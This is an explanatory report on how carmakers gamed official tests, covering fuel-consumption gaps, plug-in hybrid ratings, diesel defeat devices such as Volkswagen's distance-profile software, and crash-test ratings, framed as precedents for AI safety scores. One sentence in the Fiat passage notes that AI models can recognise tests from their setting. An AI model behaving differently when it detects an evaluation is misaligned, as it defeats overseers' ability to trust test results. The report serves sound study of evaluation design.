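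A widening gap between official and on-road fuel consumption can make progress look much larger than it is. Suppose a carmaker replaces a model with an official consumption of 7.0 litres per 100 km with one rated at 5.0 litres, a 29% improvement. If the gap was 9% for the old model and is 40% for the new one, the cars use 7.63 and 7.0 litres on the road, so the driver saves only 8%. With the ICCT's revised figures of 4% and 37%, the saving would be 6%.

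The best evidence that regulation caused the rise comes from Reynaert and Sallee. They obtained records of 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 Dutch drivers, most of them in company cars, who entered their mileage each time they refuelled. The gap was about 12% for models released in 1998 and almost 55% for those released in 2014. It grew mostly after the EU announced its limit. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km for 2006 models to less than 4 litres for 2014 models, while consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9.

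Reynaert and Sallee adjusted in several ways for heavier traffic, different drivers and older cars, which could also have widened the gap, and still found that it had grown by 34 to 46 percentage points by 2014. The gap did not grow faster for diesel cars, which are more efficient, as it should have if people drove less carefully when their cars needed less fuel. Reynaert and Sallee conclude that about 65% of the official improvement since the policy began was false. They count this as gaming, although the figure probably includes some legitimate technology that worked better in the test than on the road.

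The gap grew for every large carmaker examined, and the spread between models did not widen much. The test may therefore have given buyers a reasonable idea of which of two new cars used less fuel, but it was much less useful for comparing a new car with an old one.

### Who gained and who lost

Reynaert and Sallee argue that gaming the tests probably left buyers better off overall, because honest compliance would have made cars more expensive. Buyers still paid more for fuel than the official figures implied, by £350 a year for British drivers, according to an ICCT estimate reported by Auto Express.

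They argue that gaming the tests affects buyers in two ways. Buyers who believe a false fuel figure may choose the wrong car. Gaming also changes prices. Without regulation, it makes cars look better, so companies can charge more and both effects harm buyers. Under a strict emissions limit, it saves companies the cost of meeting the limit, and they pass some of the saving on to buyers through lower prices.

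Reynaert and Sallee compared the sizes of these effects by simulating the 2007 Dutch car market with a required 5% cut in average emissions. When companies met the target honestly, by changing prices to steer buyers towards efficient models, the median price rose by €1,860. Gaming avoided this increase. Over a wide range of assumptions, the benefit from lower prices was about ten times the harm from mistaken choices.

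The result holds only if fuel-saving technology costs buyers more than it saves them. EU engineering studies suggested that modest improvements would pay for themselves. If so, buyers would benefit from honest compliance and lose that benefit when manufacturers game the test. Economists disagree about how far to trust such studies, because engineers may overlook some of the costs.

Even if buyers gained, others lost. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that the missing CO2 reductions cost $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, valuing the damage from a ton of CO2 at $40. Governments lost revenue from taxes tied to official emissions. Honest companies were at a disadvantage. In the simulation, regulation roughly tripled what a single company could gain by gaming while its rivals stayed honest. If both buyers and sellers benefited, neither had much reason to complain, which may help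 explain why the gap grew for so long.

### The Hyundai and Kia case

In the United States, the law was more explicit about how to prepare a test car, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated some of the carmakers' tests in its own laboratory. In 2012 it found that Hyundai and Kia had overstated the mileage of many models. The companies lowered the ratings of about 900,000 cars from the 2011 to 2013 model years, mostly by one or two miles per gallon, and offered to pay owners for the extra fuel.

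Much of the problem came from the coast-down tests. The government alleged that the companies had tested at favourable temperatures, taken advantage of tailwinds and used their best results instead of the average. The companies blamed honest mistakes in their procedures. In 2014 they agreed to a civil penalty of $100 million and gave up emission credits the government valued at over $200 million.

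The overstatement was small compared with the gap in Europe at the time, yet it cost the companies far more. The EPA could act because its rules defined a proper test and its staff could repeat the measurement. In Europe, much of the gap came from practices the rules permitted.

### Correcting the label or changing the test

American drivers had complained about optimistic mileage ratings since the 1970s. From the 1985 model year, the EPA reduced every city result by 10% and every highway result by 22% before printing the label. A car that achieved 30 miles per gallon in the city test and 40 in the highway test would be labeled 27 and 31. This was a simple way to correct the average error, but it did not account for differences between cars. A company that found a way to gain 10 miles per gallon in the city test still gained 9 on the label.

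From the 2008 model year, the EPA based fuel economy labels on five test cycles instead of two. The new cycles covered fast driving with hard acceleration, hot weather with the air conditioning on, and a start at -7°C. The average city rating fell by about 12% and the average highway rating by about 8%. For many models, companies could still estimate the results of the new tests with a formula based on the original two. The labels seem to have become good guides to ordinary driving. *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, an ICCT press release reposted by Sonnenseite, described the figures for American consumers as "very accurate" on average.

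The label's corrections gave buyers a more realistic number, but American fuel economy standards continued to use the two original test cycles without those corrections. Whether a carmaker could be fined therefore still depended on the old test.

Europe changed the test for both purposes. The WLTP is longer and faster than the NEDC, takes account of optional equipment and corrects for any charge the battery loses. For cars registered in 2018, Díaz and colleagues found a gap of 30% with the NEDC and about 8% with the WLTP. A better test can narrow the gap in this way even if no car uses less fuel. *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) gives an earlier estimate that WLTP emissions were 21% higher than NEDC emissions. At that ratio, a car that emitted 40% more on the road than its NEDC value would emit only about 16% more than its WLTP value (1.40 ÷ 1.21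 ≈ 1.16).

The change also briefly gave companies a reason to overstate their cars' emissions. The EU planned to set later targets as percentage cuts from a WLTP starting point, so a higher starting point would make the targets easier to meet. In 2018 the Commission reported signs that some companies were declaring higher values than they had measured, and the EU changed the rules. Inflated values may be one reason the first WLTP gap was so small.

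### Fuel meters in every new car

Since 2021, new combustion and hybrid cars in the EU have had to carry a meter that records their lifetime fuel use and distance travelled. Companies collect the readings wirelessly or when the car comes in for service. National authorities have also collected them at roadworthiness inspections since 2023. The EEA, the EU's environment agency, publishes the results. Its latest dataset, from September 2026, covers 9.9 million cars and vans.

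The Commission's first results, in its 2024 report, showed a gap of 21% for petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021, but the data covered only 7% of new cars that year and over-represented heavy ones. Díaz and colleagues used later data on about 8 million cars, weighted to match sales, and found a gap of 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. Their figures from the website Spritmonitor are 5 to 7 percentage points lower, probably in part because few company cars appear on the site.

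Both sources show a rise of about 1.5 percentage points over those two years, and the Spritmonitor gap then levelled off in 2024. The Government of the Netherlands' *Real world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (2025), a study of fuel cards, also found that the gap for petrol and diesel cars had been growing again since 2022. So far the growth is much slower than under the NEDC and too small to show that companies have learned to game the new test.

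Meters can also show whether a test ranks companies correctly. Across 2021 to 2023, the average gap was 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault, excluding plug-in hybrids. At these gaps, if each company sold a car with an official consumption of 5.0 litres per 100 km, the Toyota would use 5.45 litres on the road and the Renault 6.3. Even a Renault with an official figure of 4.5 litres would use slightly more than the Toyota. These are averages over many models and drivers, so they do not prove that Renault games the test. Buyers of different makes may drive differently, and Toyota sells many hybrids.

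Meter readings do not yet affect the targets. Under EU law, the Commission must work out by the end of 2026 how it could adjust each company's CO2 result from 2030 if the gap grows. Díaz and colleagues argue that the data would allow this as early as 2027. Fully electric cars do not yet have to report such data, although the Dutch study found that their energy use on the road was rising while their official energy use was falling.

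### Plug-in hybrids and the assumed share of electric driving

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains, along with a petrol or diesel engine. Its emissions depend heavily on how often the owner charges it, which a laboratory cannot measure. The WLTP therefore combines two results, one with the car drawing on its battery and one with the battery depleted, using an assumed share of driving known as the utility factor:

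official CO2 = utility factor × CO2 with a charged battery + (1 − utility factor) × CO2 with a depleted battery

Suppose a car emits nothing while its battery lasts and 150 grams per kilometre afterwards. A utility factor of 80% gives it an official value of 30 grams. If the owner drives only 30% of the distance on electricity, the car emits an average of 105 grams, three and a half times the official value.

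This is close to what the meters first showed. The Commission found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 139 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with an official value of 40 grams. We can estimate the share of electric driving by assuming that a plug-in with a depleted battery emits as much as the average petrol or diesel car, which was 149 grams in the test and 180 grams on the road. The official value then implies that about 73% of the distance is driven on electricity, and the road value implies about 23%. Both shares are probably somewhat low because plug-ins are heavier than the average car, but they show that the official test greatly overestimated electric driving.

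The gap has grown since then. Díaz and colleagues put it at 265% for cars registered in 2021 and 401% for those registered in 2023, so the newer cars emitted about five times their official value. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, a September 2026 analysis by the clean-transport campaign group T&E, used the EEA's data for 220,000 cars registered in 2024. These cars emitted an average of 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with an official value of 24 grams. A year earlier, the figures were 138 and 28 grams. About three-quarters of the increase in the ratio came from the lower official value, and the rest from higher emissions on the road.

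The utility factor rises with a car's electric range, so a company can lower the official emissions value by fitting a larger battery, whether or not owners charge it. Mercedes had by far the largest gap among the makes with enough data. Its plug-ins registered in 2023 emitted about seven times their official value.

These errors matter because companies can use plug-ins to meet their CO2 targets. T&E reports that combustion cars registered in 2024 emit an average of 169 grams per kilometre on the road, only 24 grams more than plug-ins. If road emissions are 19% above the official value, such a car would be officially rated at about 142 grams. Replacing it with an average plug-in would lower the company's official emissions by 118 grams, about five times the reduction on the road.

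The EU decided in 2023 to lower the utility factor in two steps. The first began to apply in 2025, and the second was due in 2027. Carmakers lobbied against the second step, and in late November 2026 the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). The Commission said the delay would give companies time to improve their cars and encourage longer ranges. EU member states and the European Parliament can still object.

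The main problem with the test score for plug-in hybrids is that many owners charge their cars less often than the test assumes. A longer electric range lets owners drive further on electricity only if they charge. Delaying the correction keeps rewarding carmakers for charging that does not happen. The European Commission now has measurements from hundreds of thousands of these cars, which is enough evidence to correct the score. The correction would make the targets harder to meet at a time when European carmakers are losing ground to Chinese rivals.

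### How much the cars really improved

Under the EU's standards, the average emissions of new cars fell about half as much on the road as in official figures. Díaz and colleagues estimate that the official average fell by 26% between 2009 and 2020, while the average on the road fell by 12%. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average fell by 28% and the average on the road by 15%.

After 2018 the source of the improvement changed, and nearly all of the real reduction came from fully electric cars, which emit no CO2 from the exhaust. Among other new cars, official emissions fell by 16% but emissions on the road fell by only 1%. An electric car's official exhaust figure of zero is correct however people drive, so a company cannot lower it further by tuning the car to the test.

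These averages do not show what would have happened without the standards. Cars might have used more fuel as buyers moved to heavier models, so the standards may have achieved more than the averages show. On the other hand, electric cars also benefited from cheaper batteries and government subsidies, though the standards probably contributed to their growth too, because each electric car a company sells lowers its average. By 2025, according to the EEA, fully electric cars made up 18.9% of new registrations, up from 14.4% a year earlier, and the official average had fallen from 106.7 to 96.7 grams per kilometre.

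## Diesel emissions tests and software that detected them

Much of the European gap in fuel consumption came from practices that the test rules allowed. Regulators have accused several makers of diesel engines of going further by using software that cut pollution during an emissions test and let it rise on the road. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that 11 million of its diesel vehicles had such software. American regulators had accused seven makers of truck engines of much the same thing in 1998.

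### Why a car gains from polluting more

A diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel. The heat of combustion makes nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and soot. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains the drawbacks of the three main ways engineers can reduce these gases.

| Method | How it reduces NOx | What it costs |
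|---|---|---|
| Exhaust gas recirculation | Returns some of the exhaust to the engine's air intake | More soot |
| Storage catalyst | Traps NOx for 30 to 300 seconds, then clears it during 2 to 10 seconds of running on extra fuel | More fuel and more soot |
| Urea injection | Sprays a urea solution into the exhaust to break down NOx | A more complex system and a fluid that someone has to refill |

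Soot clogs the filter that keeps it out of the air, so the car has to burn the filter clean about every 500 km. This takes 10 to 15 minutes and needs a very hot exhaust. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filters would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, although the standard required 120,000.

A carmaker that weakens these controls outside the test can sell a car that uses less fuel or needs less maintenance, without changing the car's test result. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers whose measurements exposed Volkswagen, lists running costs, engine costs and warranty claims among the things manufacturers must balance against emissions. Cornish mine owners accepted a lower duty once they saw what they were spending on repairs, but diesel drivers had no such reason to object, because most of the harm from NOx falls on other people.

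### The truck engines of 1998

The Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) reports that in October 1998 seven companies that made 95% of America's heavy-duty diesel engines agreed to spend more than $1 billion to settle charges that they had used defeat devices. The official test lasted 20 minutes and simulated stop-and-go city driving, according to Truckinginfo's *Engine Manufacturers to Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines*. The engines met the NOx limit in this test, but at highway speed their software switched to a mode that saved fuel and produced up to three times the limit.

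The government estimated that 1.3 million of these engines emitted 1.3 million tons of excess NOx in 1998, or about one ton each. It said this equaled the NOx from 65 million additional cars, or 50 cars per engine.

The companies denied polluting illegally. Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test* reports that they felt betrayed by the EPA, which they said had known about the designs. Saving fuel at a steady speed is ordinary engineering, but long-distance trucks spend much of their time on highways, so a limit that holds only in city driving does little to control their pollution. Because the companies settled, no court decided who was right.

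The civil penalty was $83.4 million, or about $64 per engine. The companies also had to pay for cleaner new engines, recalls, extra testing and research, which brought the total to about $800 per engine.

The EPA had discovered the problem in 1997 by testing one company's engine, and the settlement required the companies to pass additional tests. *Comparison of a Work-Based Window Method to NTE Method* (Music, 2011) describes the real-world tests of truck engines that manufacturers also had to conduct by 2011. For passenger cars, regulators still relied on laboratory tests.

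### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

In 2012 the ICCT began looking for someone to measure the emissions of European diesel cars on American roads. Engineers at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). They tested three cars with portable instruments that sampled the exhaust during driving. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports results from five Californian routes that included highways, cities and hills. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested two of the cars in its laboratory.

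| Car | Main NOx control | Laboratory result, as a share of the limit | Road result, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | Storage catalyst | About 50% | 15 to 35 |
| Second Volkswagen | Urea injection | About 40% | 5 to 20 |
| Car from another maker | Urea injection | Not tested | At or below 1, except about 10 on hills |

The report did not name the makers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. The first emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory.

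Several details made innocent explanations less likely. The engineers had checked all three cars for faults and found none. The laboratory test included a cold start, which usually raises NOx, whereas the road tests began with warm engines. The second Volkswagen met the limit while cruising at 120 km/h on flat roads during a trip of almost 4,000 km, so its equipment could work. The third car, which had the same type of equipment, met the limit on most routes.

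None of this proved that Volkswagen had cheated. Hills and hard acceleration raise emissions in any car, and a badly designed emissions control system could do well in the laboratory and poorly on the road without any intent to cheat. Thompson and colleagues warned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars they tested.

The regulators therefore asked Volkswagen to explain the results. The company blamed technical problems and, in December 2014, began to recall about 500,000 cars for a software update. CARB then tested updated cars in the laboratory and on the road and found that NOx emissions were still too high. The regulators said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted that the cars had a defeat device, and on 18 September the EPA issued a notice of violation. In some conditions, the cars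 had emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of NOx.

### How the software recognised a test

Contag and colleagues worked out the details from the code in the engine's control computer and from technical documents that car enthusiasts had traded online. They could not be certain that all the documents were genuine, but they checked important parts against the code.

The software kept the car in its clean mode until some signal ruled out a test. This default was safer for a company that wanted to cheat, because treating an ordinary trip as a test used a little more fuel, while missing a real test could make the car fail. General Motors had used a simpler method in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Emissions tests at the time took place with the air conditioning off. When a driver turned the air conditioning on, the engine received a richer fuel mixture, which solved a stalling problem but pushed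 carbon monoxide above the limit.

Volkswagen's software used several signals to detect a test. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted ranges were wide enough to include most ordinary trips as well as tests.

The more important check compared distance with time. A test cycle fixes a car's speed at every second, and therefore the distance it has covered. The software contained upper and lower limits on distance that closely followed the official cycles. In the US city test, for example, a car covers 17.8 km in 31 minutes, so a car that has gone 40 km by then is not taking that test. Once a trip went outside the limits for every stored cycle, the software switched to its road mode.

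Versions from 2007 stored five of these distance profiles, and later ones stored seven and then ten. Some of the newer profiles were loose enough to match many ordinary trips, and one matched ten official cycles. Engineers added a steering check to these profiles. Because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered, the software ruled out a test if the steering wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from centre for over a second. Contag and colleagues found the check in four versions of the software, apparently released in December 2014, when CARB was already investigating.

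Outside the test, the software could change the timing and amount of fuel injection and return less exhaust to the engine. The evidence suggests that the supplier, Bosch, wrote the code and that Volkswagen chose the settings for each model. Contag and colleagues built a program to look for the distance checks automatically. It successfully analysed 924 versions of Volkswagen's software and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. Of those 406, 333 had at least one active profile.

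The same researchers found a much simpler method in a Fiat 500X. Its software cleaned the storage catalyst less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds. The European test at the time lasted about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had stated that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, but a timer can have the same effect as one without detecting anything about the test. Keeping the speed schedule secret would have made Volkswagen's distance checks useless without affecting Fiat's timer. Secrecy has a similar limit with AI models that recognise tests from their setting.

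Reading the code took less than two minutes per version on average, much less time than a test on rollers takes. But the program could find only devices that used distance profiles, so it would have missed the one in the Fiat. A road test can reveal excess pollution even if nobody knows how the software causes it. The two methods work well together because the code can then show whether the excess was deliberate.

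### What the excess pollution did to health

Researchers estimate the deaths from excess NOx in three steps. First, they multiply the extra emissions per kilometre by the distance the cars travelled. Then they use an atmospheric model to estimate how much fine particle pollution and ozone the NOx forms, and where. Finally, they apply results from earlier health studies that relate exposure to the risk of early death.

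Steven Barrett and colleagues used this method in 2015 for about 482,000 Volkswagen cars in the United States. They estimated that the excess emissions from 2008 to 2015 would cause 59 early deaths, with a range of 10 to 150, and that fixing the cars by the end of 2016 would prevent about 130 further deaths. A 2017 study by Guillaume Chossière and colleagues estimated about 1,200 early deaths in Europe from 2.6 million affected cars sold in Germany. That is almost four times as many deaths per car as in the United States, probably in part because more people in Europe live close to the pollution.

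Volkswagen caused only a small part of the excess NOx emissions from diesel vehicles. Susan Anenberg and colleagues estimated in 2017 that diesel vehicles in 11 major markets caused about 38,000 early deaths in 2015 by emitting more NOx than their certification limits allowed. Most of the excess came from trucks and buses. The estimate includes all emissions above the limits, whether caused by a defeat device, poor design or a lenient test.

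All these totals depend heavily on the models, and nobody can identify the individuals who died. But even the lowest estimates show that a misleading test result can seriously harm people who never bought or used the product.

### Moving the test onto the road

After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. An article from the University of Michigan reports that about 90% exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and that average emissions were more than six times the limit. European officials had evidence of the problem before the scandal. When the ICCT (2014) published road measurements of 15 diesel cars, a working group at the European Commission was already preparing on-road tests.

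The EU began to require these tests for new models in September 2017. A technician fits portable instruments to the car and drives it for 90 to 120 minutes in cities, on country roads and on motorways. Traffic and weather vary, so no two tests follow quite the same speed schedule. The result must stay below the laboratory limit multiplied by a conformity factor, which allows for the lower accuracy of portable instruments. Euro 6, the EU emissions standard of the time, set the limit for diesel cars at 80 milligrams per kilometre.

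| New models from | Conformity factor | Highest permitted road result (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

The first factor was much larger than measurement error alone justified, because it also gave companies time to improve their cars. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged it as an unlawful weakening of the limit. They won in 2018 but lost on appeal in 2022, when the EU's highest court ruled that the cities had no right to bring the case. The lenient factor was still a large improvement. A car at six times the limit emits 480 milligrams per kilometre, almost three times what the 2017 rule allowed. Roadside measurements have since found that diesels approved under the on-road rules emit much less NOx than earlier Euro 6 models.

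A manufacturer could still tune a car to the range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that the road test permits, or prepare one car especially well. National authorities therefore also test cars that have been in use for some time, and independent laboratories can do the same. Remote sensing measures cars on ordinary trips, when the software has no test to recognise. A roadside instrument shines a beam of light through the exhaust of passing cars and estimates the ratio of NOx to carbon dioxide. It captures each car for less than a second, so one reading means little, but thousands of readings can reveal a model that pollutes too much. The ICCT (2020) argued that wider use of remote sensing in the United States could uncover unreported defects, tampering by owners and undiscovered defeat devices.

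Regulators also need to know why emissions change. Scientific American explained in 2015 that most cars have software that adjusts emission controls in certain conditions, such as when the engine needs more power to climb a hill. These systems, called auxiliary emission control devices, can be legal. American manufacturers already had to describe them when applying for approval, and the EU introduced a more detailed disclosure requirement in 2016. Disclosure will not stop a company that is willing to lie, but it lets officials compare a car's behaviour with the company's description and makes concealment an offence they can prove without measuring any pollution.

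The latest standard, Euro 7, keeps the NOx limit for diesel cars at 80 milligrams per kilometre, but requires cars to meet emissions limits for longer and carry systems that monitor their own emissions. Under the 2024 regulation, it applies to new models of cars and vans from 29 November 2026 and to all other new cars a year later. If the sensors are reliable, they will give regulators on-board measurements of NOx, as fuel meters already do for fuel consumption.

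### Where courts draw the line

Courts still disagree about what counts as a defeat device in cars built before on-road testing. Many diesels have a "temperature window", software that returns less exhaust to the engine in cold weather, which raises NOx. Manufacturers argue that this protects the engine. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that temperatures below 15°C are normal in Europe, as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. The court also ruled that a device that operates for most of the year in normal driving is illegal, even if it prevents engine damage that could cause an accident. Volkswagen replied that its windows began at 10°C and that the ruling supported its position.

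The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability* (2025) that a company cannot escape liability for an unlawful device by pointing out that regulators approved the car. National courts may limit a buyer's compensation to 15% of the purchase price if that amount is adequate for the loss.

London's High Court took a much narrower view in July 2026, in claims by about 1.6 million people. Its summary of *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) defines a defeat device as one that senses a feature of the test and whose purpose is to make emission controls work better during it. It was not enough to show that the controls worked less well on the road. Both sides had agreed that the law did not require these cars, built between 2012 and 2017, to meet the test limits in ordinary use.

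Under this definition, the judge rejected most of the claims about 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. She ruled against a coolant temperature device in some Mercedes cars and a fuel injection strategy in some Peugeot and Citroën cars. According to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026), she also found that the Mercedes device did not make the emission controls less effective. Under a broader definition, she would have found more defeat devices, including some in cars from each of the lead manufacturers.

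The broader definition is easier to enforce with road measurements because it depends mainly on what the device does. But it may also cover software that protects the engine, so courts have to decide which exceptions are reasonable. The narrower definition targets deliberate cheating but requires evidence of purpose, which usually means access to a company's code or documents. Even the effect can be hard to prove, and the judge found that no method of isolating one software setting's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory.

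In October 2026 the judge refused the claimants permission to appeal, so they must ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports that Mercedes has told a London court it owes buyers nothing because they suffered no loss.

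### Exposing the fraud and deterring the next one

Independent measurement exposed both the truck engines and Volkswagen. The ICCT spent less than $70,000 on the Volkswagen measurements. But measurement alone would probably not have ended the fraud, since Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year. It confessed after CARB had repeated the tests and the regulators threatened to keep its new diesels off the market.

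Penalties can discourage companies from cheating again only if they expect to be caught. Suppose a defeat device saves a company $300 per car and costs it $800 per car if regulators find it. With a 25% chance of discovery, the expected cost is $200 per car, so cheating is profitable. Raising the chance to 50% raises the expected cost to $400, which is more than the device saves. Regulators can therefore strengthen deterrence by raising the penalty, measuring more cars, or both.

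Cummins, one of the seven companies in the 1998 settlement, later agreed to pay $1.675 billion over claims that some of its diesel engines had defeat devices, with another $325 million expected for recalls and other remedies, according to Local News Matters. It did not admit wrongdoing.

Volkswagen paid far more. *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a July 2026 news report in the Norwegian publication Teknisk Ukeblad, puts the company's fines and compensation at more than €32 billion, or about €2,900 for each of the 11 million vehicles. Most of the money went to the United States, where Volkswagen had sold only a small share of the cars. A European manufacturer could reasonably have concluded that cheating was much riskier in America than at home.

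It is hard to tell how much these payments changed companies' behaviour, because on-road testing arrived in Europe at about the same time. Mercedes removed its coolant device with an update in December 2015, three months after the EPA's notice to Volkswagen. Deterrence might explain this, but the company could have had other reasons. Contag and colleagues found distance profiles in Volkswagen software dated as late as October 2016, but did not establish that every version still raised emissions. Where the repairs worked, recalls had a more direct benefit than penalties because they reduced pollution from cars already on the road.

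## Crash test ratings for new cars

A crash test rating is a grade for how well a new car protects people in a few standard collisions. It is the closest engineering precedent for a public AI safety score, because independent testers compare named products and measure safety directly. Drivers of cars with good ratings are less likely to die in real crashes. But some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that the testers hit.

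### How testers produce a rating

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, started the first major crash test programme in the late 1970s and has rated cars since the 1979 model year. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American car insurers, began its crash ratings in 1995. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) published its first results in 1997.

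The testers usually buy cars from dealers, so manufacturers have little chance to prepare them specially, as they could for Europe's old fuel test. NHTSA cannot test every model. *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, explains that NHTSA picks models it expects to sell well and those with structural changes or better safety equipment.

In NHTSA's frontal test, the car hits a fixed barrier at 35 mph (56 km/h). A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat, and one the size of a small woman sits beside it. Sensors measure the forces on each dummy. For many years, the minimum test required by law ran at 30 mph. The extra 5 mph gives the car 36% more energy to absorb, which makes the differences between cars easier to see.

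Engineers then use the results of earlier injury research to convert each reading into the chance of a serious injury, meaning one that would put a person in hospital. NHTSA combines the chances for the different parts of the body as if they were independent:

overall risk = 1 − (1 − head risk) × (1 − neck risk) × (1 − chest risk) × (1 − leg risk)

Suppose the risks are 4% for the head, 3% for the neck, 5% for the chest and 2% for the legs. The overall risk is about 13%, which earns four stars.

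| Stars | Chance of serious injury |
|---|---|
| Five | Below 10% |
| Four | 10% to 15% |
| Three | 15% to 20% |
| Two | 20% to 40% |
| One | Above 40% |

If a better seat belt cut the chest risk to 1%, the overall risk would fall to 9.7% and the car would gain its fifth star. Further improvement would not change the rating. A car with a 21% risk gets the same two stars as one with a 39% risk.

IIHS grades cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its original test, now called the moderate overlap test, a car traveling at 40 mph (64 km/h) hits a barrier that crumples with 40% of the car's front. The grade depends on the dummy's readings, how far the structure pushes into the cabin, and how well the belts and airbags control the dummy's movement.

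### The Rover 100 and the "impossible" fourth star

Euro NCAP released its first results on 4 February 1997. Until then, European carmakers had to pass only basic legal tests, and nobody published the results. Euro NCAP rated seven small cars on a scale with a maximum of four stars. Two cars earned three stars, four earned two, and the Rover 100 earned one.

Euro NCAP (1997) reports that in the Rover's frontal test, the driver's door split apart and the pillar beside the windscreen moved back 488 mm. What Car?, a British magazine, reports in *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* that Rover withdrew the car soon afterwards because the results had put off so many buyers. The car was based on a 1980 design, so Rover may have been likely to withdraw it soon even without the test.

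Leading manufacturers attacked the tests as so severe that no car could earn four stars. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017) records that the Volvo S40 earned four stars five months later, the only one of 13 family cars to do so in that round. Its windscreen pillar moved 48 mm, a tenth as far as the Rover's, although the Volvo was about 50% heavier and so had more energy to absorb.

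After the Renault Laguna became the first car with five stars in 2001, critics again suggested that the requirements were too severe, this time for a small car. According to the European Commission, the small Renault Modus met them in 2004. The industry's objections were therefore a poor guide to what its engineers could do. Some manufacturers that had opposed the ratings later used them in advertisements.

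### Whether drivers of better-rated cars survive more often

Comparing the death rates of different models is a bad way to check a crash test rating, because death rates depend heavily on who drives the cars. A sporty car popular with young men may have many fatal crashes even if it protects people well.

Kahane (1994), in a study for NHTSA, avoided most of this problem by looking at head-on collisions between two cars. Both drivers are in the same crash, so it hardly matters which one was driving more carefully. He found 396 fatal head-on collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and NHTSA had tested both models or close equivalents. He then used the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes to predict how many drivers would die in each group.

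In 125 of these collisions, one car had recorded a chest deceleration above 56 g in the test and the other had not. In the cars with the worse readings, 80 drivers died, compared with 68.2 expected. In the other cars, 74 died, compared with 77.6 expected. The risk in the better cars was therefore 19% lower:

1 − (74 ÷ 80) ÷ (77.6 ÷ 68.2) = 0.19

*Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) made a similar comparison for the IIHS ratings, using 12 years of federal records of fatal crashes. In Sweden, *Developments in car crash safety* (Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues) compared Euro NCAP stars with police records of about 202,000 two-car crashes and hospital records of about 58,000 injured people.

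| Study | Comparison | Difference for the better-rated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Kahane | Good and poor NHTSA scores, head-on collisions | 20% to 25% lower risk of death |
| Farmer | Good and poor IIHS ratings, head-on collisions | 74% lower odds of death (95% interval 28% to 91%) |
| Farmer | Good and poor IIHS ratings, all two-vehicle crashes between similar vehicles | 34% lower odds of death, not statistically significant |
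| Kullgren and colleagues | Five and two Euro NCAP stars | 22% lower risk of serious or fatal injury, 40% lower risk of death |

Farmer estimated that drivers of cars with good ratings had 74% lower odds of dying, but IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real-world crashes* (2004) told the public that they were 74% "less likely to die". If the driver of the poor car had a 50% chance of dying, 74% lower odds would give the other driver a 21% chance, which is 59% lower. The interval around Farmer's estimate is also very wide. Kahane's estimates are probably a little high, because he chose some of his dividing lines to give the largest difference. But he tried many ways of separating good cars from poor ones, and all of them showed a significant benefit.

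The ratings predict severe harm much better than minor harm. Lie, Kullgren and Tingvall (2005), in *Comparison of Euro NCAP test results with Folksam car model safety ratings*, found no relationship between stars and the risk of any injury, but each extra star went with a 12% lower risk of a severe or fatal injury. *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* found that cars with three or four stars were, as a group, about 30% safer than those with two stars or no rating, but noted that the relationship might be weaker for individual models.

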